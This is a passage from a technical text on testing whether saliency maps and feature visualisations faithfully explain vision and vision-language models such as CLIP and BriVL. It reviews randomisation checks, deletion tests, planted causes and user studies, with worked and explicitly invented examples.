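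Very different functions can have the same peak. Two models may both give their highest score for "baseball field" to the same generated picture, even if one also gives high scores to all photographs of ballparks and the other only to those taken under floodlights. Nobody could tell the two models apart by looking at the picture. Such a picture is guaranteed to show how a model scores other images only under very strong assumptions, for example that the scoring function f is constant, or that it is a straight line with a single input.

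This statement covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualisations of ordinary networks usually mislead. Training may well produce networks for which the peak is a fair guide to the rest, but you can't tell from the picture whether this is true of a particular model. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to come up with ideas about a network but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well.

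## Testing whether a map or picture is faithful

A heat map can look right even if it has nothing to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled the maps that some saliency methods produced for an image classifier. On a photograph of a ballpark, an edge detector would trace the base paths, and a viewer who mistook the result for a saliency map could easily conclude that the classifier recognises them.

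Looking at a map only tests whether it is plausible. Testing whether it is faithful requires changing the weights, the prompt or the image and seeing what happens. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a map that fails them isn't worth testing further.

### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method produces the same map for that network and the trained one, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

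Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks in two ways. In the first, called cascading, they randomised the layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and redrew the map at each stage until the whole network was random. In the second, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They used Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

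Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as more of the network was randomised. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map however much was randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backprop's.

In another experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backprop's map for the digit 0 still covered most of the digit. Few people could retrain CLIP on 400 million images with shuffled captions, so randomising the weights is the practical test for models of that size.

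Some methods pass or fail depending on how one compares the maps. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In its maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and when Adebayo and colleagues took them into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

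The multiplication explains why the shape survives. In this invented example, the input is a light digit on a black background:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Product | Gradient, random | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.6 | 0.00 |
| Background | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Digit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.7 | −0.56 |
| Digit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

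If the signs are ignored, both products pick out the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication, and the maps from partly randomised networks looked random. With a text classifier, the maps changed with or without the multiplication, probably because adding up many values for each word lets positive and negative ones cancel. They recommend comparing maps with and without it. Moeller and colleagues' method for CLIP also multiplies by the difference from a neutral input, so the same comparison is worth making there.

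### The dispute over the randomisation test

A method can fail this test even if it responds to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network responds mainly to it. A good method could therefore highlight the digit in both the trained and the random network. They built tasks in which the trained network should attend to something more specific, and on those tasks Guided Backprop's maps differed between the trained network and a random one.

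A method can also pass without explaining anything. The structural similarity index, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009, two patches with a covariance of 0.03 score 0.75, while two unrelated patches score 0.01. Low similarity counts as success here, so a method that produces pure noise does almost perfectly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that the test can't separate sensitivity to the weights from noise in the maps, which makes it unsuitable for ranking methods. When they covered parts of images instead, Guided Backprop did clearly better than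 the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

Their other objection concerns randomising only the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that let information bypass a layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones. Because the model had changed only partly, a faithful map should change only partly too.

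A map should still depend on the model's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right as long as the randomisation really changes the model. For CLIP, it is best to randomise the whole image encoder, repeat this with several sets of random weights, and report how much both the map and the similarity score changed.

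*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and measures how much the map changes as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. By that measure, a map whose high and low values swap completely counts as unchanged. CLIP's patch similarities often come out inverted in this way, so a signed correlation is safer.

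### Swapping the prompt

The next test changes only the text and keeps the model and photograph the same. Some methods are certain to fail it. Zhao and colleagues note that attention rollout doesn't depend on the class. CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so a map made only from that encoder's attention weights is identical for "baseball field" and "submarine". Such a map may show where the encoder gathers information, but it can't explain why the image matches a phrase.

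For other methods, one needs to decide how small a change is too small. Harmless rewordings provide a reference. Suppose we correlate the original map with the maps for three kinds of replacement prompt and average over 100 photographs:

| Replacement prompt | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, reworded | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| A rival class | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| An absent object | 0.35 | 0.94 |

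Method B fails because replacing the prompt with an unrelated one changes the map hardly more than rewording the prompt does. Method A passes. Its 0.90 for the rival class is not a problem, because a ballpark can match both "baseball field" and "football pitch" largely through the same grass and stands.

As with reordered prompts, matching maps count as a failure only if the model treats the two texts differently. A pass shows that the text influences the map, but not that it does so correctly. A program that drew a new random pattern for every prompt would also pass, so the remaining tests change the image.

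### Deleting and inserting regions

If a map is faithful, covering its brightest regions should lower the score faster than covering regions chosen at random. Here are invented scores for the ballpark:

| Covered so far | Map's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One region | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Two regions | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.227 | 0.277 |

Covering the first region on the map lowers the score by 0.10, compared with only 0.02 for the first random region, so the map's first region does matter to the score. The evidence for the second region is weaker, because covering it as well lowers the score by a further 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the second random region. The map may have ranked it too high, or the score may have had little further to fall. We could check by covering the whole photograph. If the score is then 0.17, the map's first two regions already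 account for nearly all of the possible fall.

We need many random orders, since a single one might happen to begin with the infield. With 100, we can count how many lower the score as fast as the map does. The random regions should be the same size as the map's and about as far from the centre, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. If the map does no better than the random orders, it has failed for that photograph, unless its regions duplicate each other as the two dogs did in the earlier example.

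Insertion reverses the process, starting from a blank or blurred image. The main objection to both tests is that a photograph with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the model has lost evidence or because the image has become strange. Random orders only partly control for this, since a grey square in the middle of the infield and one in the sky aren't equally strange.

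In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of map on a small multimodal language model. They measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer, on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the full image 100. On one set of photographs, restoring the 5% of pixels that each map ranked most important gave scores between −2.7 and −11.8, so all seven maps made the original answer less likely than a blank image did. With 30% restored, the scores ranged from 10.6 to 39.7. A few fragments on a blank image apparently mislead the model, so the start of an insertion curve may be a poor measure of the map's faithfulness.

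To keep the images closer to natural photographs, Binder and colleagues filled the covered regions from a blurred copy of the same image. However, blurring doesn't always hide what was there.

Another way to make covered images familiar to the model is to retrain. Researchers cover the regions the map ranks highest in every training image, train a new model on the covered images and measure its accuracy. But this tests a different model. If the infield is covered in every training image, the new model can learn to recognise ballparks by their floodlights, and its high accuracy wouldn't show that the original ignored the infield. Retraining a model as large as CLIP would also take too much computation to be practical.

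Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, avoid altering the pixels when they draw their maps. Their method, CCI, works like this:

1. Group CLIP's patch vectors into clusters of similar patches, for instance seven per image.
2. For one cluster at a time, block all attention to its patches in every layer and head.
3. Record how far the similarity score falls.
4. Colour each cluster according to its share of the total fall.

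On ImageNet, CCI beat Grad-ECLIP at both deletion (0.181 against 0.246) and insertion (0.418 against 0.384). Part of the advantage may come from CCI's design, because it chooses regions by removing them, and the tests then remove or restore those regions. Blocking attention also isn't completely natural for CLIP, which never trained with patches missing. Agarwal and colleagues still replaced pixels with random noise to score the maps.

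No filling is neutral, so it makes sense to run the deletion test with two or three, such as grey, a blurred copy and noise. If the map beats random regions with all of them, the choice of filling is unlikely to be the reason.

### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows in advance which regions of an ordinary photograph the model uses. One way to test a map is therefore to create images in which the cause of the model's output is known, and check whether the map highlights it.

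Yona and Greenfeld did this by placing two small ImageNet pictures in one image. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group, so a network could do well only by finding that picture and ignoring the other. After further training on this task, a small classifier was about 77% accurate. In their examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop maps for this retrained classifier highlighted only the espresso. The maps for an untrained network, and for the classifier before this training, covered both pictures.

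They also added a rectangle or a circle to images of handwritten digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each network's maps highlighted what it was trained to identify. Both networks received the same images, so this is a good test of whether a map responds to what a network has learned. They show only example maps, though, so we can't tell how often either method gets the cause wrong.

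With CLIP, one can plant a known cause without any training, because written words can change its classification, as the meerkat covered in the word "iPod" showed. One can add a written label to a photograph and map the margin between the "iPod" and "meerkat" scores. Computing this margin with and without the label first shows whether the label changed it. If it did, the map should be brightest on the letters, and the share of maps that are brightest there over 100 photographs gives a simple score.

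A method that misses such an obvious cause shouldn't be trusted with harder ones. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the letters are compact and have a strong effect, while the natural cause might be faint and spread over the whole field. It helps to plant a diffuse cause too, such as a change of background. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, but it barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Maps for the classes with large drops should put more weight on the background of the original photographs. But the editing model may also have altered the objects, so the cause is less certain here than with a pasted label.

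### Repeating a generated picture

A network visualisation has no photograph whose regions could be covered. What can be tested is whether a feature comes back when the random seed, the image prior and the model change. Suppose a judge who doesn't know the prompts counts how many of 20 pictures contain striped grass:

| Model and image prior | "baseball field" | Empty string |
|---|---|---|
| First model, penalties and random shifts | 17 | 1 |
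| First model, pretrained generator | 19 | 12 |
| Second model, penalties and random shifts | 4 | 0 |

The stripes don't depend on the seed, and the first model favours them under both priors. The generator also produces stripes in 12 of 20 pictures without the prompt, so the 19 in its row is weaker evidence than the 17 in the row above. The second model rarely produces stripes, so we can't say that CLIP models in general associate ballparks with striped grass, but this doesn't undermine a claim about the first model alone.

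A feature that appears in none of twenty runs could still appear in as many as 14% of further runs.

The randomisation test also works here. With random weights in the image encoder, the procedure should no longer produce a picture of a ballpark. If a pretrained generator still produces one, the original picture wasn't evidence about the model. Even a feature that appears in every repetition may arise in a way that has little to do with how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations.

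### Why a faithful map can miss the object

Many papers score maps against hand-drawn outlines or boxes around objects, using either overlap or the pointing game, which counts how often the map's brightest point falls on the object. Both measure localisation, which matches faithfulness only if the model relies on the object.

In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP correctly recognises a water ouzel, a bird that lives beside streams, but apparently from the surrounding water. A faithful map of that decision is bright on the water, so it fails the pointing game and overlaps badly with the bird. A program that outlined the most prominent object in every photograph, without consulting CLIP, would score higher. High localisation scores are therefore most informative when something else, such as a deletion test, has shown that the model uses the object, and least informative for finding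 out whether it uses the background, because faithful maps score worst when it does.

Gong and colleagues turned localisation into a training goal. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their map adds up what each visual token contributes directly to the score of an output word, much like Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP, and it follows attention from the image through the written reasoning to the answer. For each of 8,080 questions, someone had drawn a box around the region needed to answer it. The model wrote eight responses to a question, and training made the better ones more likely. A response earned a reward for a correct answer, a reward for the right format, and another equal to

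(brightness of the map inside the box) / (brightness of the whole map)

Comparing the stages of training shows what the map reward added. The last column averages nine benchmarks:

| Version of the model | Brightest point in the box | Share of the map in the box | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 19.3% | 65.1 |
| After training on examples of reasoning | 29.0% | 23.7% | 66.0 |
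| With rewards for answer and format | 32.6% | 25.3% | 67.1 |
| With the map reward as well | 38.6% | 30.1% | 68.6 |

More than half of the improvement in the pointing game came without any reward for the map. The map reward raised the benchmark average by 1.5 points. Over half of that gain came from SalBench, which involves finding the odd one out in an image, and the average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 0.8. The model still seemed to improve, since the average rose from 66.0 to 68.0 when Gong and colleagues rewarded only the map and not correct answers.

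Such training can also improve the map without changing what the answer depends on. The map includes only direct contributions, so training could shift these into the box and raise the reward while the decisive information still came from the background through other tokens.

Changing the pixels can distinguish these possibilities. Gong and colleagues added noise inside or outside the boxes. Weak noise inside the box lowered the original model's accuracy by 10.0 points and the final model's by 16.4, so the final model's answers depend more on the boxed region. Gong and colleagues also claim that background noise did less harm after training, but their printed accuracies don't support this. The columns seem to be out of order, and whichever way one reads them, background noise did at least as much harm after training as before. They also compared the final model with the original instead of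 the version trained without the map reward, so the earlier stages of training may explain some of the difference.

They tested the map's faithfulness only on a smaller model, before any of this training. Rewarding a map for looking right can make it less faithful, so anyone who trains a model like this should repeat the deletion test afterwards. The boxes can also leave out evidence that a good answer needs. If a question about a player's position depends on the lines of the field, training with a box around the player penalises the model for using those lines.

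### A limit on what a map can guarantee

A map can pass all these tests and still not answer the question someone has about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and standard methods based on Shapley values meet both conditions.

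If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, such a map can do no better than random guessing at telling how the model behaves near the input. The same holds for some questions about whether the model relies on a misleading feature. An invented example with a single region, which fades in from fully covered to fully visible, shows how this can happen:

| Visibility of the infield | Model A | Model B |
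|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Completeness requires the infield's value to be 0.10 for both models, but slightly fading the infield lowers model A's score and raises model B's. The two maps are the same, so no one could detect this difference from them.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that maps of ordinary trained networks are usually no better than guesses. In the example, the value of 0.10 correctly gives the effect of covering the infield completely. Methods that discard negative values, such as Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP, fall outside the theorem because their values aren't complete, but that is hardly an advantage. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then running the model on suitably altered inputs. In the example, one extra run with the infield at 90% answers the question.

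### Whether maps help people predict a model

Another way to test a map is to check whether it helps people predict what the model will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 participants study a classifier's decisions, with or without maps, and then predict its decisions on new images. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a misleading background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it classified leaves that most people can't identify. They didn't help with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Maps seem most useful when they point to something specific that people would not have guessed.

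*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people more inclined to trust the model's predictions, even wrong ones, and people couldn't reliably use the explanations to tell which predictions were correct.

Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller study with Grad-ECLIP, in which participants judged which caption CLIP would match more strongly with an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. The evidence for an improvement is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.065. The study also asked only about CLIP's preference between captions, which participants could answer by choosing the caption with the tidier map, without knowing which regions caused the preference or what would happen if those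 regions changed.

Other studies measure approval or trust instead of prediction. Gong and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to rate the maps for 10 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.6 for the original model to 4.5 after training. These ratings are evidence of plausibility, because the volunteers were asked to favour maps that looked coherent and relevant to the question, criteria close to those the training had rewarded.

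Relying on approval is risky because people may accept explanations too readily. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues. Participants who received an explanation with each recommendation accepted the AI's decisions more often, including the wrong ones. The study wasn't specific to heat maps, but its results are consistent with those in *HIVE*.

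*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) usefully separates the two qualities. It showed people invented explanations that were strongly or weakly faithful and that did or didn't match what a person would look for, in all four combinations. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model, which again measures trust. The same four combinations would work for prediction. Researchers could show people a photograph and its map, ask them to predict how far the score will fall when a marked region is covered, and then cover it.

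## Using a map to explain classification accuracy

Even a faithful map describes only how a model scores one photograph, while classification accuracy is measured over a whole dataset. A feature can explain high accuracy only if it appears in many of the images and changes which class scores highest. It can explain why one model beats another only if the two models also use it differently. Fei and colleagues put a convincing picture next to a good result for BriVL without checking these conditions.

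### BriVL on aerial photographs

BriVL and three versions of CLIP classified two collections of aerial photographs zero-shot. UC Merced has 21 classes of land use with 100 images each. AID has 30 classes and 10,000 images, taken in different countries and seasons and under different imaging conditions. CLIP received the English class names, and BriVL received a Chinese translation.

| Model | UC Merced, all 21 classes | AID, all 30 classes |
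|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 50.19% | 46.01% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 54.81% | 48.05% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x4 | 56.67% | 50.96% |
| BriVL | 58.43% | 58.12% |

Guessing would score 4.8% on UC Merced and 3.3% on AID, so BriVL did well for a model trained on hardly any aerial photographs. With only five UC Merced classes to choose from, it scored 82.41%, while ZSSC, a method designed for aerial scenes, scored 58.7%.

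BriVL's lead over the best CLIP version on UC Merced is 1.76 percentage points, or 37 of 2,100 images. That could be chance, unless the two models mostly get the same images right. The 7.16-point lead on AID is far too large to be chance. Fei and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that BriVL handles complicated situations better, but image size could also explain it. AID's images measure 600 by 600 pixels, the size BriVL works with, while the best CLIP version tested shrinks them to 288 by 288. UC Merced's images measure only 256 by 256, so BriVL's larger input would help less there. Shrinking the AID images to 288 pixels before giving them to BriVL would test this explanation. All three CLIP versions tested were convolutional, so the comparison also leaves out CLIP's vision transformers.

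Fei and colleagues generated a picture from noise for the text "baseball field viewed from above" and drew red lines around a small area shaped like a sector of a circle, which is roughly how a ballpark looks from the air. They wrote that this provides a "direct explanation" of BriVL's performance on aerial photographs.

### One picture and thousands of classifications

The picture covers only one class. In UC Merced, where all classes are the same size, a perfect result on one class contributes 4.8 percentage points to the overall accuracy. More than 53 of BriVL's 58.43 points must therefore come from the other 20 classes, for which there are no pictures. Fei and colleagues don't report the accuracy for ballparks, so BriVL may be bad at recognising them. They did publish results by category for Chinese news headlines, where BriVL beat a text-only model in 10 of 15 categories and did worse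 in the other 5.

The picture and the classification also used different texts. Both the preprint and Fei and colleagues' published article describe classifying with the class names alone, and they mention "viewed from above" only for the picture. Those added words may have produced the aerial shape. A picture for "baseball field" alone might show a pitcher at eye level, in which case BriVL would be classifying aerial photographs with an embedding that doesn't produce an aerial picture.

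Wording could also affect the comparison with CLIP, which received only the class names. Caldeira and colleagues report that averaging prompts raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points, twice BriVL's lead on UC Merced.

There is nothing to compare the picture with. If CLIP's picture for the same text also had a sector, the shape could not explain why BriVL did better than CLIP. The shape also would not help BriVL tell the two classes apart if its picture for "park viewed from above" had a sector too. The red lines draw attention to the sector, which viewers might not have noticed otherwise.

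Fei and colleagues' interpretation still has some support. They made this picture without a pretrained generator, so the sector can't come from a generator's training photographs. The picture and the classification also rely on the same similarity score. If the added words had produced nothing aerial, that would have been some evidence against BriVL linking ballparks with their shape from the air.

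BriVL's developers searched its training data for "baseball field" to check whether the model had simply seen many aerial photographs of ballparks. Most of the related images had an ordinary camera perspective. They conclude that BriVL has somehow learned to transfer changes of perspective to new kinds of image, and they see "hints of common sense reasoning" in this.

The search makes it less likely that BriVL memorised aerial photographs, but it could easily have missed some. If one image in 100,000 were an aerial photograph of a ballpark, a collection of 650 million would contain 6,500 of them. The collection also pairs images with loosely related texts by design, so the text paired with such a photograph may not mention baseball. BriVL could also have learned the shape from photographs taken high in the stands, or from diagrams of the field, without any general ability to change perspective.

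The picture is therefore consistent with BriVL recognising ballparks by their shape, by their mix of brown and green, or by the car parks around them.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start by making pictures for every class from the exact text used for classification. Ten starting points for each of AID's 30 classes and two models would give 600 pictures. People who don't know the prompts would choose a class for each picture from the full list. The share of correct choices would measure how recognisable a model's pictures of a class are, and the researchers could correlate it with the model's accuracy on that class. With 30 classes, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be chance.

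Even a strong correlation would not be enough. Beaches may be easy to draw and easy to classify for any model, simply because they look distinctive. The comparison between models is more informative, as these invented results show:

| Class | BriVL's pictures recognised | CLIP's pictures recognised | BriVL's accuracy | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 92% | 80% |
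| Baseball field | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 71% | 70% |
| Railway station | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 41% | 40% |
| School | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 28% | 15% |

Within each model, classes with more recognisable pictures have higher accuracies. But BriVL's lead over CLIP comes from beaches and schools, where its pictures are no better than CLIP's. On ballparks, its pictures are much better, but its accuracy is almost the same. The pictures would then give some indication of which classes are easy, but they wouldn't explain why BriVL is more accurate than CLIP.

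To find out whether the sector itself affects the classification, one has to change it in real aerial photographs. An editor could remove the sector by repainting the bare earth of the infield as grass, leaving everything else unchanged. A second version of each photograph would have an area of the same size repainted elsewhere, to control for the damage that any editing does. A third could keep the sector's shape but change its colour. Adding a sector to photographs of ordinary parks would test whether the shape is enough to make BriVL answer "baseball field".

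Suppose the results for ballparks came out like this:

| Version of the photographs | BriVL | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 70% |
| Other area repainted | 84% | 69% |
| Sector repainted | 60% | 66% |

Removing the sector lowers BriVL's accuracy by 24 points more than the control does, and CLIP's by only 3 points more, so BriVL's lead disappears. This would be good evidence that the sector explains BriVL's advantage on ballparks. But that 15-point advantage in one of 30 equally large classes would add only 0.5 points to overall accuracy. BriVL would need similar advantages in more than fourteen classes to account for its 7.16-point lead on AID.

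### Logos on trucks

Maps have led to well-tested explanations, usually of mistakes. In a famous early case, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a watermark that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the experiment with another network and found the watermark on its map too. It also explains that researchers call this the Clever Hans effect after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's behaviour.

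Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint of an article that appeared in 2025, looked for the same effect in CLIP. Their maps don't use a text prompt. They explain why the image encoder gives two photographs similar embeddings, by dividing the product of the two embeddings among pairs of patches. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation first traces each entry k of an embedding back through the network and gives every patch a share of it. The contribution of patch i in one photograph and patch j in the other is then

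C_ij = Σ_k r_k(i) r′_k(j)

where r_k(i) and r′_k(j) are the two patches' shares of entry k. In this invented example, the embeddings have two entries and each photograph has two regions:

| Region | Share of entry 1 | Share of entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph, logo | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First photograph, truck | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second photograph, logo | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Second photograph, truck | 0.2 | 0.3 |

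The two logos together contribute 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.30, and the two trucks contribute 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.14. The mixed pairs add 0.19, which brings the total to 0.63, the dot product of the two embeddings. The photographs are similar mainly because both have a logo.

Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in two photographs of garbage trucks, where CLIP's similarity depended on a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images without text, relied on the truck itself. This suggested that a classifier built on CLIP's embeddings would use the writing as a shortcut.

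They tested this on ImageNet's eight truck classes by training a simple classifier on each model's embeddings. Then they put a logo on every test image, so that the presence of a logo no longer helped distinguish the classes.

| Model under the classifier | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its text-responsive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
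| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only unmodified CLIP lost much accuracy, so the logo didn't cause the loss by covering up the trucks. For the second row, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the features in an early layer that responded most to text, and the loss almost vanished. Unmodified CLIP's drop is fairly small. It amounts to 18 of 400 photographs if they used all of ImageNet's standard validation set, which has 50 per class. But the results of the two interventions support each other, which makes the explanation much more convincing than the map alone would.

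The second row also shows that CLIP didn't need the writing in the logos to reach a high accuracy, since it still scored 85.2% on the original images without its text-responsive features. The map led to the cause of a weakness that the ordinary test had missed, but it doesn't explain why CLIP classifies trucks well.

Kauffmann and colleagues' other examples have less support. On photographs of fish, the maps for all three models highlighted the people holding the fish, and CLIP's highlighted faces in particular. The researchers tested the models on only the photographs that contained people, with the classes rebalanced. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Barlow Twins, 3.6 for SimCLR and 2.7 for CLIP, whose drop was hardly more than the 2.0 for the network trained on class labels. Choosing a subset of photographs also gives weaker evidence than editing them, because photographs with people may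 be harder to classify for other reasons, such as a smaller or partly hidden fish.

The medical example shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on a shortcut. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, separated chest X-rays with and without COVID-19 with an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified every X-ray from one of the two sources, which had no COVID-19 cases. In the other source, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 scans of healthy patients (40%). The maps showed that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 scans by the writing on them, which would make it hard for the classifier to separate sick and healthy patients in the second source, where such writing is common. This explanation is plausible, but 25 scans is a small sample, and the main results include no test with the writing removed.

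### Errors that come from the background

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI, their method of blocking attention to groups of similar patches, to count how many of CLIP's errors come from backgrounds. For every misclassified photograph, they

1. drew the CCI map for the class that CLIP predicted,
2. used a segmentation model, GroundedSAM, to separate the objects in the foreground from the background,
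3. compared the map's overlap with each of the two, and labelled the error as driven by one or the other, and
4. asked GPT-4o, for errors driven by the foreground, whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

They first applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that splits animal photographs into an easy and a hard set to study the influence of unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. If backgrounds caused the difference, errors driven by the background should be much more common in the hard set, but they made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. Confusion between similar animals accounted for 60.4% of errors over the whole benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a model relies on backgrounds.

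Their own benchmark, COVAR, varies the background on purpose. It builds on the edited photographs from the previous section, which show objects from 33 ImageNet classes against new backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues altered each of these 33,000 images in 11 further ways, for a total of 396,000. These are some of the results for OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches:

| Images | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background |
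|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| Also mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Also rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Also seen from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Also with a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

A new viewpoint and a smaller object lower accuracy by about the same amount, but only the smaller object comes with many more errors attributed to the background. The maps therefore show a difference that accuracy alone would not. The pattern was similar across the 18 models tested. The most accurate model averaged 56.8% over all kinds of alteration, and 30.4% of its errors with small objects were still attributed to the background.

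However, part of the increase for small objects may come from the maps themselves. Agarwal and colleagues enlarged the surroundings by a factor of up to eight. If that factor applies to each side, an object that filled the original photograph ends up 28 pixels wide, which is less than two patches. A map made of patches can hardly highlight such an object without also highlighting the background next to it. This could also be why, among models trained on the same data, the one with 32-pixel patches had more errors of this kind than the one with 16-pixel patches (50.7% against 30.5%).

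The maps probably miss some effects of the background too. On images with a new background, the method attributes only 15.6% of errors to the background. Those errors affect about 7.5% of the images, but CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points. Some of the difference may come from objects that the editing damaged. But a map for a wrong answer can also only highlight what is in the image, so it can't show that CLIP needed a background that has been removed. Suppose CLIP recognises a ballpark partly by its stands, and the editing replaces them with sand dunes. The map for CLIP's wrong answer may then fall on the players, and the method would attribute the error to the foreground, although changing the background caused it.

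The same problem affects the argument about CounterAnimals, where unusual backgrounds may lower CLIP's accuracy mainly because the usual ones are missing. The most reliable evidence comes from comparing CLIP's predictions for the same object in different settings, which doesn't require a map. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the predictions by setting and found that railway tracks often led CLIP to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train", regardless of the object in front of them.

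### Confidence from four heat maps

Before measuring anything, Baldrati, Bertini and colleagues (2023) used Grad-CAM maps to judge whether CLIP could recognise works of art in NoisyArt, a collection of web images with a written description of each work. *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval* shows four of the maps they drew for the descriptions. The maps were brightest on the parts of the images that the researchers considered most significant, which "made us confident that CLIP would work very well" on artworks.

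As expected, CLIP did better than earlier methods. It matched images with the correct description in 60.27% of cases, compared with 34.93% for the best earlier method, and a classifier trained on its image embeddings reached 86.63% accuracy, compared with 74.89%. Baldrati and colleagues point out that CLIP may have seen some of the test images during training, which would make the comparison less fair.

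The good result doesn't mean that the maps were a sound basis for predicting it. Recognising an artwork means telling it apart from the others in the collection. A map that covers a statue shows that CLIP found the statue, but maps for the descriptions of other statues might look the same. CLIP also chose the wrong description for about 40% of the images. If the maps for those images were equally well placed, nobody could have used the maps to predict which images CLIP would get right. A simple test would have been to draw maps for a random sample of correct and incorrect answers and ask people to guess which were which. Without such a test, the evidence that CLIP works well on artworks came entirely from the accuracies.

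### From a map to an explanation

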